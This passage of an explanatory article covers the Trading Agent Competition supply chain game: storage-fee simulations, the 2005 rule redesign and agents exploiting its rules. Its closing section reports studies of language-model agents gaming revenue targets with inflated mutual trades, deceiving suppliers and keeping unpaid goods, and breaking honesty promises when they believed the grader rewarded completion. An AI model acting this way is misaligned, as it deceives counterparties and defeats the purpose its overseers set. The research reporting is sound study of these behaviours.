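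Zhang argued that adjusting the price formula could not fix a market in which suppliers ignored demand, and that lottery effects persisted in the 2004 final. The designers changed the supplier rules again for 2005. According to the later Southampton paper, the designers also wanted to deter agents from requesting large quantities they did not intend to order.

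## Whether any storage fee could have stopped the stockpiling

The organisers raised the storage fee fivefold during the 2004 tournament, but agents kept stockpiling. The fee may still have been too low. After the tournament, Kiekintveld and colleagues spent six months simulating games to find out whether higher fees reduced day-0 buying at all, whether the heavy buying was a rational response to the 2004 rules, and whether any fee could have brought it down to an acceptable level.

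This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. Economists usually use theory to predict how people will behave under each set of rules. The Michigan team instead extended the method they had used on the 2003 game, simulating the game under several fees and estimating the equilibria for each. Vorobeychik and colleagues called this approach empirical mechanism design in their 2006 paper on the same problem.

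### A different game for each fee

The model has two stages. First the designer sets the storage fee θ (the Greek letter theta). The agents see the fee, and each then chooses how much to order on day 0 without knowing what the others have chosen. Each value of θ changes what the agents can earn, so it creates a different game with its own equilibria:

Γθ = [I, {Sᵢ}, {uᵢ(s, θ)}]

Here I is the set of agents, Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to agent i, and uᵢ(s, θ) is agent i's profit when the agents play strategy profile s under fee θ.

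If sᵢ is the size of agent i's day-0 order, the total is φ(s) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆. The designer wants this total to stay at or below some threshold α, which gives the objective

W(θ) = 1 if the largest φ(s) in any equilibrium of Γθ is at most α, and 0 otherwise

The designer must find a storage fee θ for which W(θ) = 1. The game may have several equilibria, and the designer can't control which one the agents settle into, so a fee succeeds only if it keeps orders down in all of them. A designer who knew how likely each equilibrium was could instead judge a fee by its average result, weighted by those probabilities.

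A fee can be expensive without changing anyone's behaviour, as the two fishing boats show. Suppose a harbour authority wants to protect the near ground and charges a daily fee to fish there. If we ignore random strategies, one boat goes near and the other far when there is no fee. The near boat earns $600 minus the fee. It would earn $200 if it joined the other boat at the far ground, so it stays where it is until the fee passes $400. A $300 fee therefore halves its earnings, but it keeps fishing the near ground. Raising the fee to $450 drives it away, but the two boats then earn $400 in total, down from $1,000 without a fee.

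### Six months of simulated games

To make the problem manageable, the Michigan team let each agent choose only how much to scale its day-0 orders. All six agents were copies of Deep Maize, which usually ordered 11,800 units per supplier and component on day 0, and each multiplied that amount by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5.

The sum of the six multipliers could range from 0, meaning no early buying, to 9. At 9, the agents would request 106,200 units of each component from each supplier on the first day, or 97% of the 110,000 the supplier can nominally make in a whole game.

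The team tested storage fees of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200% a year. Six agents each had six strategies to choose from, giving 462 strategy profiles per fee and 2,310 in total. The team played 2,670 games covering about 10% of the profiles, or roughly 12 games per profile tested.

They used two methods to look for equilibria in this partial data. The first was to predict the missing payoffs. For each fee, they picked ten profiles at random, played each five to ten times, and fitted three formulas that estimated an agent's profit from the six multipliers. One was a quadratic regression, whose equilibria they could calculate directly. The other two estimated profit mainly from the results of similar profiles. For these, they searched for equilibria using replicator dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly shifts weight towards strategies with above-average earnings.

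The second method was a directed search. For each profile in the data, a program calculated the most that any agent could gain by switching to another multiplier, counting only switches already simulated. The profile with the smallest such gain was the most promising candidate for an equilibrium, so the program next simulated untried switches from it. If one of those switches was very profitable, another profile became the leading candidate. The team ran 12 to 32 rounds of this search for each fee. Their prediction was the range of day-0 totals across the profiles in which no tested switch gained an agent as much as $2.5 million.

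### Higher fees helped, but not enough

All the methods showed day-0 buying falling as the fee rose, as the organisers had expected. The next table shows how far this effect fell short of stopping the stockpiling. Totals are in multiples of Deep Maize's usual order, and the last two columns convert them into units per supplier and component.

| | Total day-0 order | Units | Share of nominal capacity for the game |
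|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 100%, the fee in the 2004 final | 3.0 to 4.5 | 35,400 to 53,100 | 32% to 48% |
| Target for the 320% test | under 2.0 | under 23,600 | under 21% |
| Simulated at 320% | 2.7 to 3.3 | 31,860 to 38,940 | 29% to 35% |

At the fee used in the final, the average agent in equilibrium would order between half and three-quarters of what Deep Maize had ordered. Actual orders in the tournament were somewhat above the high end of this range. The teams may have ordered slightly too much, or their agents may have been able to use more early parts than six copies of Deep Maize could. Either way, most of the heavy buying was a rational response to the rules.

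Kiekintveld and colleagues then looked for a fee that would bring the total below 2.0, which was still more early buying than they wanted. The upper end of the search's predictions fell as the fee rose, and they extended that trend to estimate that a fee of 320% would be enough. When they simulated it, the decline had flattened out, and the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%.

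With the fee at 320%, agents also lost money in almost every case. A higher fee might eventually have reduced the stockpiling further, but it would have produced a contest in which competent agents nearly always lost money.

### Why a fee on stock was a weak remedy

The experiments did not test why the fee had so little effect, but a likely reason is that agents paid no storage fee until their parts arrived. An agent that orders on day 0 for delivery on day 100 and uses the parts on day 105 pays for five days of storage, the same as if it had ordered them on day 90.

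In the 2004 final, Botticelli bought no processors on day 0 and paid $130 to $180 more than the other finalists for every $1,000 of base price. A rough calculation can therefore assume that ordering on day 0 saves $150 on a $1,000 part and that the storage fee applies to the full $1,000.

| Yearly fee | Storage cost per day | Days until storage uses up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.55 | 274 |
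| 100% | $2.74 | 55 |
| 200% | $5.48 | 27 |
| 320% | $8.77 | 17 |

Even with a storage fee of 320%, an agent could keep some of the discount on any part it used within 17 days of delivery. The fee gave agents a strong reason to space out their deliveries, but Deep Maize was already doing that. In the 2004 final, its parts arrived, on average, on day 88.

The fee also applied to stock unrelated to day-0 procurement. A factory needs some parts in reserve no matter when it buys them, and it may have to hold finished computers until customers want them. The six finalists in 2004 made an average profit of $1.7 million per game after paying $7.6 million each for storage. If they had held the same stock at 320%, storage would have cost them $24.4 million each, and they would have lost an average of about $15 million. They would surely have held less stock at that price, but a fee could still wipe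 out profits long before it ended stockpiling.

The agents' influence on one another probably made the fee even less effective. In the Michigan team's simulations of the 2003 game, stockpiling raised an agent's profit as long as no more than three of its five rivals also stockpiled. If the same was true in 2004, a fee that led one agent to order less would have made large orders more profitable for the others, because fewer surplus computers would have reached the market.

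### How much the simulations settle

The simulations varied only the storage fee, so they provide no evidence about the effects of changing how suppliers set prices or reserved capacity. Those pricing and reservation methods were more direct causes of the problem.

The results also depend on the choice of agents. The multiplier changed the size of Deep Maize's day-0 order but not its delivery dates. Agents free to postpone deliveries could have avoided more of the fee, so the experiment may have overstated how effective high fees would have been. But an agent better than Deep Maize at buying later might have found it easier to give up the day-0 discount. The losses at 320% may also be exaggerated, since copies of one agent tend to do badly against each other.

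The equilibria were approximate. The possible gain of $2.5 million from switching strategies was more than the $1.7 million the finalists averaged, and the search covered only the switches it had tested. More games could have shown that some apparently stable profiles were not stable. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because the search started from the same random profiles that the team used to fit the formulas.

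Leaving 90% of the profiles unexplored matters less because the result was negative. Finding one equilibrium with a high day-0 total is enough to show that a fee fails. This search could not have shown that a fee works, because that would require ruling out every such equilibrium.

Vorobeychik and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the estimated best setting approaches the true one as the data grow. That supports the method in general, but it doesn't show how accurate an estimate is after about a dozen games per profile.

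The evidence also came too late for the 2004 organisers, because these simulations took six months and the qualifying and seeding rounds lasted two weeks each.

### Later work on choosing rules by simulation

The storage-fee study tested a short list of settings one at a time. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2025) lists several later studies that took much the same approach to other problems. One compared 14 minimum-bid rules for online advertising auctions, and another compared four security levels for a network that protects messages from attackers.

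Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007) automated the search for good rules in *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*. They describe their work as a more systematic follow-up to the supply chain study, though only for certain two-player games. Their program picks a rule, estimates the equilibrium and scores the outcome. It then chooses another rule by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse option to avoid getting stuck.

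One of their examples is an auction between two roommates who both want the bigger bedroom. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets the room and pays the other

h × own bid + k × other's bid

The designer chooses h and k, each between 0 and 1. In *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012) used the program to make the winner's and loser's average gains as equal as possible. Under the starting rule, the winner paid half of their own bid (h = 0.5, k = 0), and the gap between the average gains was 2/9 of the highest value a roommate could place on the room. The program's final rule made the winner pay the loser's bid (h = 0, k = 1), which cut the gap to 1/9. The researchers proved separately that no rule of this form produces a smaller gap.

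They also let the designer impose constraints, such as requiring that participants can expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. The objective in the storage-fee study had no such constraint, and Kiekintveld and colleagues had to point out separately that agents were losing money at a fee of 320%. With a constraint on profits, the program would have rejected that fee automatically.

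Testing many rules takes a lot of computing time when each one requires a new set of simulations. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Mechanism Design: Designing Mechanisms from Data*, used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to test. They tried it on a simplified version of another Trading Agent Competition game, in which advertising networks bid for chances to show adverts to internet users. They looked for the eight minimum prices, one for each type of user, that would maximise the auctioneer's revenue. Like the Michigan team, they judged each setting by its worst equilibrium. Their search found better prices than random sampling did. Areyan Viqueira (2021), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, reports that the experiments took about five days on four 28-core machines,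 even though each of the four bidders had only two strategies.

The thesis also gives a formula for how much simulation is enough to guarantee a given accuracy:

samples needed = (Δ/ε)² × ln(2N/δ) / 2

Δ is the range of possible values, ε is the largest acceptable error, N is the number of averages to estimate, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of them is off by more than ε. The storage-fee study would have required estimating 7,560 averages, one for each strategy in each profile at each fee. If profits could vary over a range of $80 million, estimating all of them to within $2.5 million with 90% confidence would take about 6,100 games per profile, or 14 million games in total. The formula is conservative because it doesn't depend on how profits vary within that range, but the study was still far from a formal guarantee.

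Gatchel and Wellman reduced the work differently, by training a neural network to predict payoffs across a range of rules instead of building a separate model for each one. Their example was an auction in which five advertisers compete for four places on a search page and the designer sets the minimum bid. They trained the networks on minimum bids up to 8 and tested them on minimum bids up to 15.

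This kind of extrapolation went wrong in the 320% test, and some of Gatchel and Wellman's networks also extrapolated poorly. Networks that learned only average payoffs did well for minimum bids up to 8, but above that, further simulation refuted 44% of the equilibria they proposed. The figure was about 2% for networks that also used each advertiser's own valuation and quality score. With these more detailed networks, Gatchel and Wellman could be confident that the best minimum bid was below 9, while the average-payoff networks left open the possibility of a second peak in revenue at around 11.

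The equilibria in the minimum-bid study also depended on which bidding strategies it included. The study started with ten, then let an advertiser choose among them according to its own valuation and quality. This combined strategy earned enough extra that the original equilibria no longer held, even though it used only the original ten. Finding the best minimum bid with such bidders would have required adding the new strategies and solving the game again. The storage-fee study has the same weakness, since its agents could choose only the size of one order.

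In *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) consider a designer who can see participants' actions but not their payoffs. Their procedure repeatedly adjusts the rules, using those actions to estimate how far the outcome is from one that maximises the participants' combined payoff. They prove that if participants always play an equilibrium, the procedure converges on rules that produce such an outcome.

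Simulations are also useful only if the simulated participants respond to rules as the real ones would. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested this by having five language models bid in seven kinds of auction with published human results, and measuring how far the bids were from what theory predicts. The models' errors differed from people's in size, and often in direction too. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid too much, while most of the models that made errors bid too little.

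But GPT-4o and two other large models of its generation reproduced important parts of how auctions rank by difficulty for people. Both people and the models bid further from theory when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid. GPT-4o also responded to closing rules much as people had on eBay and Amazon. It placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, was less useful as a substitute for people because it played almost exactly as theory predicts.

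Shah and colleagues recommend using such simulations to compare rules, but not to predict how large people's errors will be. The organisers of the supply chain game needed more than a comparison, because they already expected a higher fee to reduce stockpiling and had to know whether the reduction would be large enough.

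## The 2005 redesign and the later years of the game

For 2005 the organisers rewrote the rules for how suppliers priced parts and promised capacity. John Collins of the University of Minnesota led the revision. According to Collins and colleagues, the original game's two basic problems were that agents could manipulate it in unintended ways and that a fairly simple agent could do well just by keeping its factory busy.

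### The new supplier rules

In 2003, suppliers answered requests one at a time in random order. Under the new rules, a supplier considered all the day's requests together. It looked for the combination of offers that would bring in roughly the most revenue, according to *CMieux* (Benisch, Sardinha and colleagues, 2006), a paper on Carnegie Mellon's 2005 entry. The discount still depended on free capacity before the delivery date, but when calculating that capacity the supplier now subtracted everything agents had requested that day as well as its existing orders.

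Four other rules affected early buying:

- **Held-back capacity.** A supplier kept about half of its future capacity for later business, so agents could no longer book all of it at once.
- **Reputation.** Each supplier tracked how much of what it offered an agent the agent actually bought. Above a threshold, the agent's reputation counted as perfect. Below it, the supplier considered the agent's requests after everyone else's, which meant higher prices and fewer parts.
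- **Reserve price.** Each request stated the most the agent would pay, and the supplier made no offer above that.
- **Down payment.** An agent paid 10% of the price when it placed an order.

Reputation became part of the pricing rule in 2005, as Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues report in *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*. The 2003 game had already moved agents that refused offers down the queue. Descriptions of the 2005 game also include held-back capacity and reserve prices. Only the 2010 retrospective by Collins and colleagues mentions the down payment, which probably also dates from 2005, since the design changed little afterwards.

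The storage cost fell in 2005. Ulrich's *An Analysis of the 2005 TAC SCM Finals* gives a yearly rate of 25% to 50%, varying from game to game, compared with an average of 100% in the later rounds of 2004. If agents stopped stockpiling in 2005, the storage cost is unlikely to have been the reason.

Zhang had proposed a more radical redesign, in which suppliers would adjust their production to demand and allocate parts by auction. The organisers kept suppliers' capacity random, although it now tended to return to its normal level.

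### What a day-0 stockpiler would have faced

Because suppliers now considered all of a day's requests together, an agent gained much less by ordering before its rivals. Suppose a component has a base price of $1,000, and five agents each request 2,500 units on day 0 for delivery by day 60. A sixth agent can make the same request that day or wait until day 1. The table shows what the sixth agent would pay per unit in each case.

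| | Buys on day 0 | Buys on day 1 | Saving from buying on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 rules | $500 | $708 | $208 |
| 2005 rules | $727 | $727 | none |

In 2003 the day-0 price ignored what rivals were requesting that day. Under the 2005 rules, the supplier would count 15,000 requested units either way, out of the 33,000 it could nominally make by day 60. (The calculation assumes that the largest discount was still half the base price and that held-back capacity counted as free. It ignores the one-day difference in the delivery period.)

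The agent could therefore wait for the first customer requests at almost no cost. *TacTex-05* (Pardoe, Stone and VanMiddlesworth, 2006), a paper on that year's winning agent, likewise notes that prices on the first two days will be about the same if rivals order heavily on the first day and little on the second. The TacTex-05 agent waited whenever it expected the second-day price to be less than 3% higher than the first-day price.

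Ordering on day 0 could still save money if rivals were going to buy heavily over the following days or weeks. But when many agents ordered that day, they now immediately raised the price for one another.

Holding back capacity also limited how much agents could stockpile. The organisers had raised nominal capacity from 500 to 550 units a day for each component a supplier made. If suppliers kept exactly half of that capacity for later, agents could book parts for at most 242,000 computers on day 0, or about 40,000 per agent. In 2003, HarTAC had ordered parts for 48,000 computers.

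The down payment was a weaker deterrent. On a $10 million order for delivery on day 100, an agent would pay $1 million about 100 days early. Even at 10% annual interest, paying early would cost only about $45,000.

### What a blocker would have faced

Deep Maize's 2003 blocking order would have failed. It asked each supplier for 85,000 units of a component, but a supplier that kept half its capacity for later could promise only 60,500 over a whole game.

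A smaller order might still have taken up most of the available capacity for a day. An agent that was offered 50,000 units and bought 14,000, the most Deep Maize could have accepted in 2003, would have bought 28% of the offer. *An Autonomous Agent for Supply Chain Management* (Pardoe and Stone, 2009) gives the thresholds for the 2006 game as 75% for processor suppliers and 45% for the others. To meet them, the agent would have had to buy 37,500 processors or 22,500 units of another component. A typical 2005 finalist used only about 14,000 of each type of processor in a game.

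The blocker could instead accept a bad reputation, which had done Deep Maize little harm in 2003. Under the new rules it would have paid more for parts whenever other agents were buying too, and its rivals could still return on day 1, as UMTac-04 had in 2004.

Pricing the day's requests together let an agent push up its rivals' prices by requesting parts it didn't want. Collins and colleagues say the reputation rule discouraged this. The reserve price made a strict rule fairer to honest buyers. In 2003 an agent learned the price only when it received an offer, so a careful buyer might have to refuse many offers. With a reserve price, it could state its limit in advance and avoid offers it would have to refuse.

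### Too many computers for the customers

The second part of the redesign was meant to stop agents from succeeding by running their factories at full capacity. With their higher nominal capacity, suppliers could make enough parts for 2,200 computers a day, just above the 2,181 that six factories could build. In the 2005 tournament games that Jordan and colleagues analysed, customers asked for an average of about 1,907 computers a day.

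If all six agents had run at full capacity throughout such a game, each would have finished with about 10,000 unsold computers, even if together they had served every customer. To sell to every customer, they would also have had to cut prices to the lowest reserve price, 0.75 times the base price of the parts.

Some teams entered full-production agents anyway. Collins and colleagues report that destructive price wars were common in the early rounds of 2005, until these agents were eliminated. Even so, TacTex-05 averaged $14.9 million in the seeding round, and several other agents made more than $10 million.

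Ulrich, who helped build TacTex-05, analysed the 2005 final and found that agents that used more of their factory capacity tended to outscore their opponents, while those that held larger stocks of components tended to do worse. The first finding seems to contradict the organisers' account, but the finalists had survived the price wars, and for them high factory use probably meant that they had the right parts and customers for their computers.

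Profits were small in the final. TacTex-05 won with an average of $4.7 million, followed by SouthamptonSCM with $1.6 million and Mertacor with $0.5 million. Deep Maize, MinneTAC and Maxon lost money.

The next table compares the three finals. All figures except the average profits come from Jordan and colleagues. Market efficiency is the total value created by trade, as a percentage of the estimated value that a central planner with full knowledge of supply and demand could have achieved.

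| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 60.1% | 54.3% | 87.7% |
| Customer demand left unmet | 42.2% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Agents' share of the gains from trade | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Suppliers' share | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Customers' share | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Average profit per agent ($M) | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

After the redesign, agents served far more customers, especially early in the game. Jordan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change in day-0 buying, since agents no longer had to wait so long for a full set of parts. The redesign did not make the agents richer, and they kept a smaller share of the gains, as one would expect from strong competition.

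Higher supplier capacity and better agents also contributed, so the rule changes don't account for all of the improvement. Jordan and colleagues warn that the changes prevent firm conclusions from comparing the tournaments. As a rough benchmark, six of the simple practice agents supplied with the game reached 54.4% efficiency under the 2005 rules, about the same as the 2004 finalists reached under the 2004 rules.

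### How agents opened the game after 2005

The finalists' opening orders provide more direct evidence about stockpiling. SouthamptonSCM and Deep Maize reached the final in both 2004 and 2005. Judging by its purchases and unsold stock, SouthamptonSCM ordered roughly 136,000 components on day 0 in the 2004 final. Pardoe and colleagues found that it averaged 22,000 in 2005. Deep Maize went from roughly 91,000 to 40,000. Mertacor ordered 18,000 in 2005, and MinneTAC and Maxon ordered somewhat less.

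TacTex-05 was the exception. Between games, it analyzed the server's logs to work out what suppliers would have charged for any order on any day, and used the average of those prices to plan its purchases for the first 80 days of the next game. Its day-0 orders jumped after the first two games of the final and kept rising, to about 95,000 components. By the later games, it was buying on day 0 nearly everything it expected to need for the first 80 days.

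The agent that won in 2005 also bought the most on day 0, ordering more than Deep Maize had in the 2003 final. But its order was enough for only about 24,000 computers, half as many as HarTAC had planned for. The six finalists' day-0 orders together came to less than 11% of what suppliers could nominally make in a game, whereas day-0 orders in 2004 had equalled about half.

TacTex-05 earned less than its two closest rivals for roughly the first 40 days, then much more until about day 90. Pardoe and colleagues trace this pattern to the limit of five requests a day for each component from each supplier. TacTex-05 had to combine many deliveries into a few large requests, and it paid more for the early batches to get the later ones cheaply.

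They also saw that large first-day orders might push up later prices, making first-day orders still more attractive. That resembles what happened in 2003, but the other finalists' orders changed little from game to game. TacTex-05 also left its own orders out of its price calculations, so any feedback would have had to come through its rivals' purchases.

An experiment showed that day 0 was no longer always the best time to buy. Pardoe and colleagues ran 30 games between two versions of TacTex-05 and four agents that had not reached the final. One version kept the buying plan it had learned in the final, and the other went on learning. The learning version immediately cut its first-day orders to the minimum its program allowed and usually bought more on the second day. It earned $0.81 million more per game than the version with the fixed plan.

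TacTex-06, which won the following year, used the same method for its opening orders. Its designers never saw a case where ordering more than 80 days ahead at the start of a game would have been worthwhile, and they found that ordering more than 40 days ahead was rarely worthwhile later on. They programmed TacTex-06 to add up to 10% to its price forecasts for distant deliveries, so that it would wait unless ordering early saved a substantial amount. In 30 test games, a version without this adjustment earned $1.42 million less than the standard agent.

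Pardoe and Stone found that TacTex-06 paid roughly the same for parts as its closest rivals during the first 70 days of the 2006 final, when it built its lead. Its advantage came from selling computers at higher prices, apparently because it predicted price changes. In tests, the agent earned $3.51 million less without those predictions. The designers had hoped for this kind of competition in 2003.

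### Had manipulation been eliminated?

Collins and colleagues wrote in 2010 that manipulation able to "subvert the purpose of the game" appeared to have been eliminated, based on the many games that 75 teams' agents had played over the years. They were organisers judging their own work, but other teams' findings support them on early buying. Pardoe and colleagues wrote that the 2005 rules had removed the feature that always made parts cheapest on the first day. Jordan and colleagues, members of the Michigan group that had studied the problem since 2003, concluded in 2007 that the redesign seemed to have made day-0 buying much less important.

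The broader claim is harder to establish, because it depends on what teams happened to try. But in 2003 rivals copied early buying within weeks, although nobody discussed it openly. A trick as powerful as stockpiling would probably have become known between 2005 and 2009.

Smaller manipulations continued, and Collins and colleagues call price manipulation common in both markets. One method used the daily report of the highest and lowest selling prices. An agent could make an isolated offer well below the current price. If a customer accepted it, that price would appear in the report as the day's lowest and might lead rivals to cut their own bids.

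As bait, selling an average order of 10.5 computers at 0.80 times the base price instead of 0.95 would cost only about $2,900 for a model with $1,850 worth of parts. An agent might aim for lower prices if it estimated that it had paid less for its parts than its rivals had, or if lower prices would bring in enough extra customers.

This manipulation worked by misleading other agents, so they could defend against it without a rule change. TacTex-06, for example, estimated prices from both the daily report and the results of its own bids, so a single odd sale should have misled it less.

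Agents also used the tolerance in the reputation rule. TacTex-06 calculated how many parts it could refuse from each supplier before falling below the threshold. It then sent small extra requests for delivery in two days, the shortest time allowed, and accepted the offers only if they were cheaper than its usual purchases. This was opportunistic, but any refusals were small, and the threshold capped them.

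### Later contests

The 2007 tournament added two specialised contests, one in price forecasting and one in long-term procurement, according to AAAI's *The Eighth Annual Trading Agent Competition* (2007). Sadeh and colleagues launched the second, called the Procurement Challenge. It focused entirely on buying ahead, which had caused so much trouble in the main game. Agents had to combine one-off purchases with long-term contracts that left some flexibility over quantity, so they could secure parts early without fixing the exact amount before they knew demand.

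In the main game, Deep Maize came third in 2006 and 2007 and won in 2008 and 2009, narrowly beating TacTex, the Texas agent, in 2009. Collins and colleagues describe Deep Maize as controlling its stock carefully, and TacTex as taking large risks by building up parts when demand and prices were low and using them when demand recovered. Stockpiling could therefore still succeed, but TacTex was now responding to conditions it could observe during the game.

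A separate contest, the Supply Chain Management League, began in 2019 as part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Its agents also run factories, but they negotiate contracts with one another instead of buying from suppliers that follow a published pricing formula. In the league's OneShot format, goods perish at the end of each day, so agents cannot stockpile.

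## What the episode shows about agents exploiting designed rules

### What kind of exploit it was

An agent can profit from a designed environment in ways its designers dislike by making a legal move, exploiting a software fault, or breaking the rules. Such a legal move is the agent's best response to the rules and the other players. A software fault is a place where the program departs from the written rules. Designers can fix faulty code and disqualify cheats, but if a legal move causes the trouble, they must change the rules or accept it.

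The rules allowed day-0 stockpiling. The public specification included the suppliers' pricing formula, and an agent that ordered heavily on day 0 paid the formula's price for parts it meant to use. In the Michigan team's experiments, stockpiling was also a best response as long as not too many rivals did the same.

One detail of the 2003 game looks like a software fault. On a plain reading of the rules as Estelle and colleagues describe them, the second agent that a supplier answered on day 0 should have paid more than the first, but the prices in the final imply that it didn't. The specification may have based prices on the capacity available at the start of the day, in which case the server worked as intended. Either way, agents could get the low price without tampering with anything.

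Blocking was also legal, but it was further from ordinary trading because Deep Maize requested far more parts than it meant to take. The designers had foreseen such requests and could have capped their size. Instead, they allowed blocking but attached a reputation penalty, which was too weak to deter it.

The organisers and the Michigan team describe the episode in different terms. Collins and colleagues write that agents could manipulate the game in unintended ways. Estelle and colleagues treat early buying as what a profit-seeking agent would do under the pricing rule, and add that people generally came to see that rule as "a design flaw". The two accounts agree on the facts, and the organisers cite the Michigan analysis as their evidence.

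The Michigan description fits stockpiling better, because a stockpiler only accepted a bargain available under the rules. "Manipulation" fairly describes blocking, which worked by requesting parts the agent did not want. "Unintended" is a less accurate word for blocking, since the designers had anticipated the tactic.

### Comparison with specification gaming

AI researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up. It could raise its score by emptying its bag on the floor and picking up the same dust again, without making the room any cleaner.

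The agents in the supply chain game don't fit this pattern well. They were scored on profit, which the designers wanted them to pursue, but the game failed to serve the designers' research purpose. Collins and colleagues say the scenario was supposed to reward careful risk management, and that it makes coordinating purchases with sales especially important. Early buying left little to coordinate, and they report that many agents in the first years ran the two largely separately.

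The comparison fits the teams better than their programs. The tournament ranking was a proxy for progress on supply chain problems, and a team could climb it by ordering early. The research still had value. Estelle and colleagues list the chance of seeing unanticipated behaviour as one advantage of studying a competition, and day-0 buying gave them a hard test for their methods of analysis.

The cleaning robot's score goes up while the room stays dirty, so anyone who watches only the score will miss the problem. But in the supply chain game, scores fell when all the competing agents stockpiled, although this became clear only in the August 2003 semifinals.

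Human programmers found the exploit. The Michigan team worked it out by reading the rules, and any team could see from the public game logs what the leaders were doing. No agent learned to stockpile or block by itself. The episode is therefore evidence about what people do when they tune programs to published rules. It doesn't establish whether trained AI systems find such exploits themselves, which researchers have started to test.

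### Openings that trained models found themselves

The closest recent parallel is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee trade in which six language-model agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The firms could trade and exchange messages for 90 simulated days, and the researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's net income. They tested eight models, each in charge of one roaster for three runs. They observed no misconduct, and no tested agent messaged the rival roaster.

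They then changed the objective. In 30-day runs, they told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. They told the agents that no other measure counted and left the method up to them. No model had reached that much revenue without a target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one of the roasters, proposed on the first day that the two rivals sell each other their starting stock at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Some rivals agreed, and both firms could then book the sales as revenue.

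Another set of runs replaced the revenue target with a target of $8,000 in net income. The accounting rules counted a sale as profit on delivery but treated purchased goods as an asset until the firm used or sold them. In one run, two copies of GPT-6 Astra each paid the other $12,000 for a kilogram of coffee that had cost about $7, so both showed a large profit. One of them then turned away real orders from retailers to avoid using up its overpriced kilogram. A version of the rules that revalued leftover stock at market prices at the end of the run removed most of the gain.

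The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the two roasters traded at inflated prices. GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster every time.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

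This is specification gaming in the full sense, because the firms met their revenue target without selling any more coffee to customers. GPT-6 Astra found the exploit by reasoning from the written rules, as the human teams had in 2003, and in one message it explained how sales and stock counted toward the score. With revaluation in force, the two copies turned to a related scheme that relied on the market price used for the revaluation. Three runs per cell is a small sample, and instructions that called profit irrelevant came close to inviting the behaviour.

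A model that looks for such openings has to pay attention to how it will be scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training strengthens this tendency. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

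Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the documents for the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and completing a coding task.

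The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

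These were research versions with planted beliefs, and the tests covered mainly coding tasks. But they suggest that a reward-seeking model may change its behaviour whenever it revises its beliefs about what its graders want. The 2003 game could not show this, because a stockpiling agent bought early on its programmers' instructions and had no representation of being scored.

Other results suggest that training does not uncover every opening. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to train small language models in a game where two firms repeatedly set prices. The model learned to keep prices near the monopoly level against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it.

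A price war would have deterred the undercutting and paid better, but none of the language models learned to start one, because they hardly ever tried it. Simpler learning programs that tried every action slowly discovered the price war. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the language models' training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where price wars had been forced.

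A small model trained by trial and error could easily miss a move like Deep Maize's blocking order. The order was nearly ten times the size of TacTex-03's largest request, and it was worthwhile only if the agent turned down most of what the supplier offered the next day. An agent that began with ordinary orders and adjusted them by trial and error would seldom try both steps together. The Michigan programmers found the move by thinking about the rules. GPT-6 Astra can do that too, so the limits of such small models are probably a poor guide to those of the strongest current ones.

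With language models, too, the line between a legal move and a breach is unclear. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which three models each started with $500 and had a year to make money from a simulated vending machine. Each model played six games alone, and then the three competed in four shared games. All three deceived suppliers, though they did not collude. GPT-6 Sol, which earned the most when playing alone (an average of $14,428), kept goods it had not paid for.

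The software let it do so, but a real company would breach its contract by doing this. Such doubts could not arise in the supply chain game, because agents exchanged only structured messages with suppliers and customers, and the server took payment for every delivery.

### Competitors as testers

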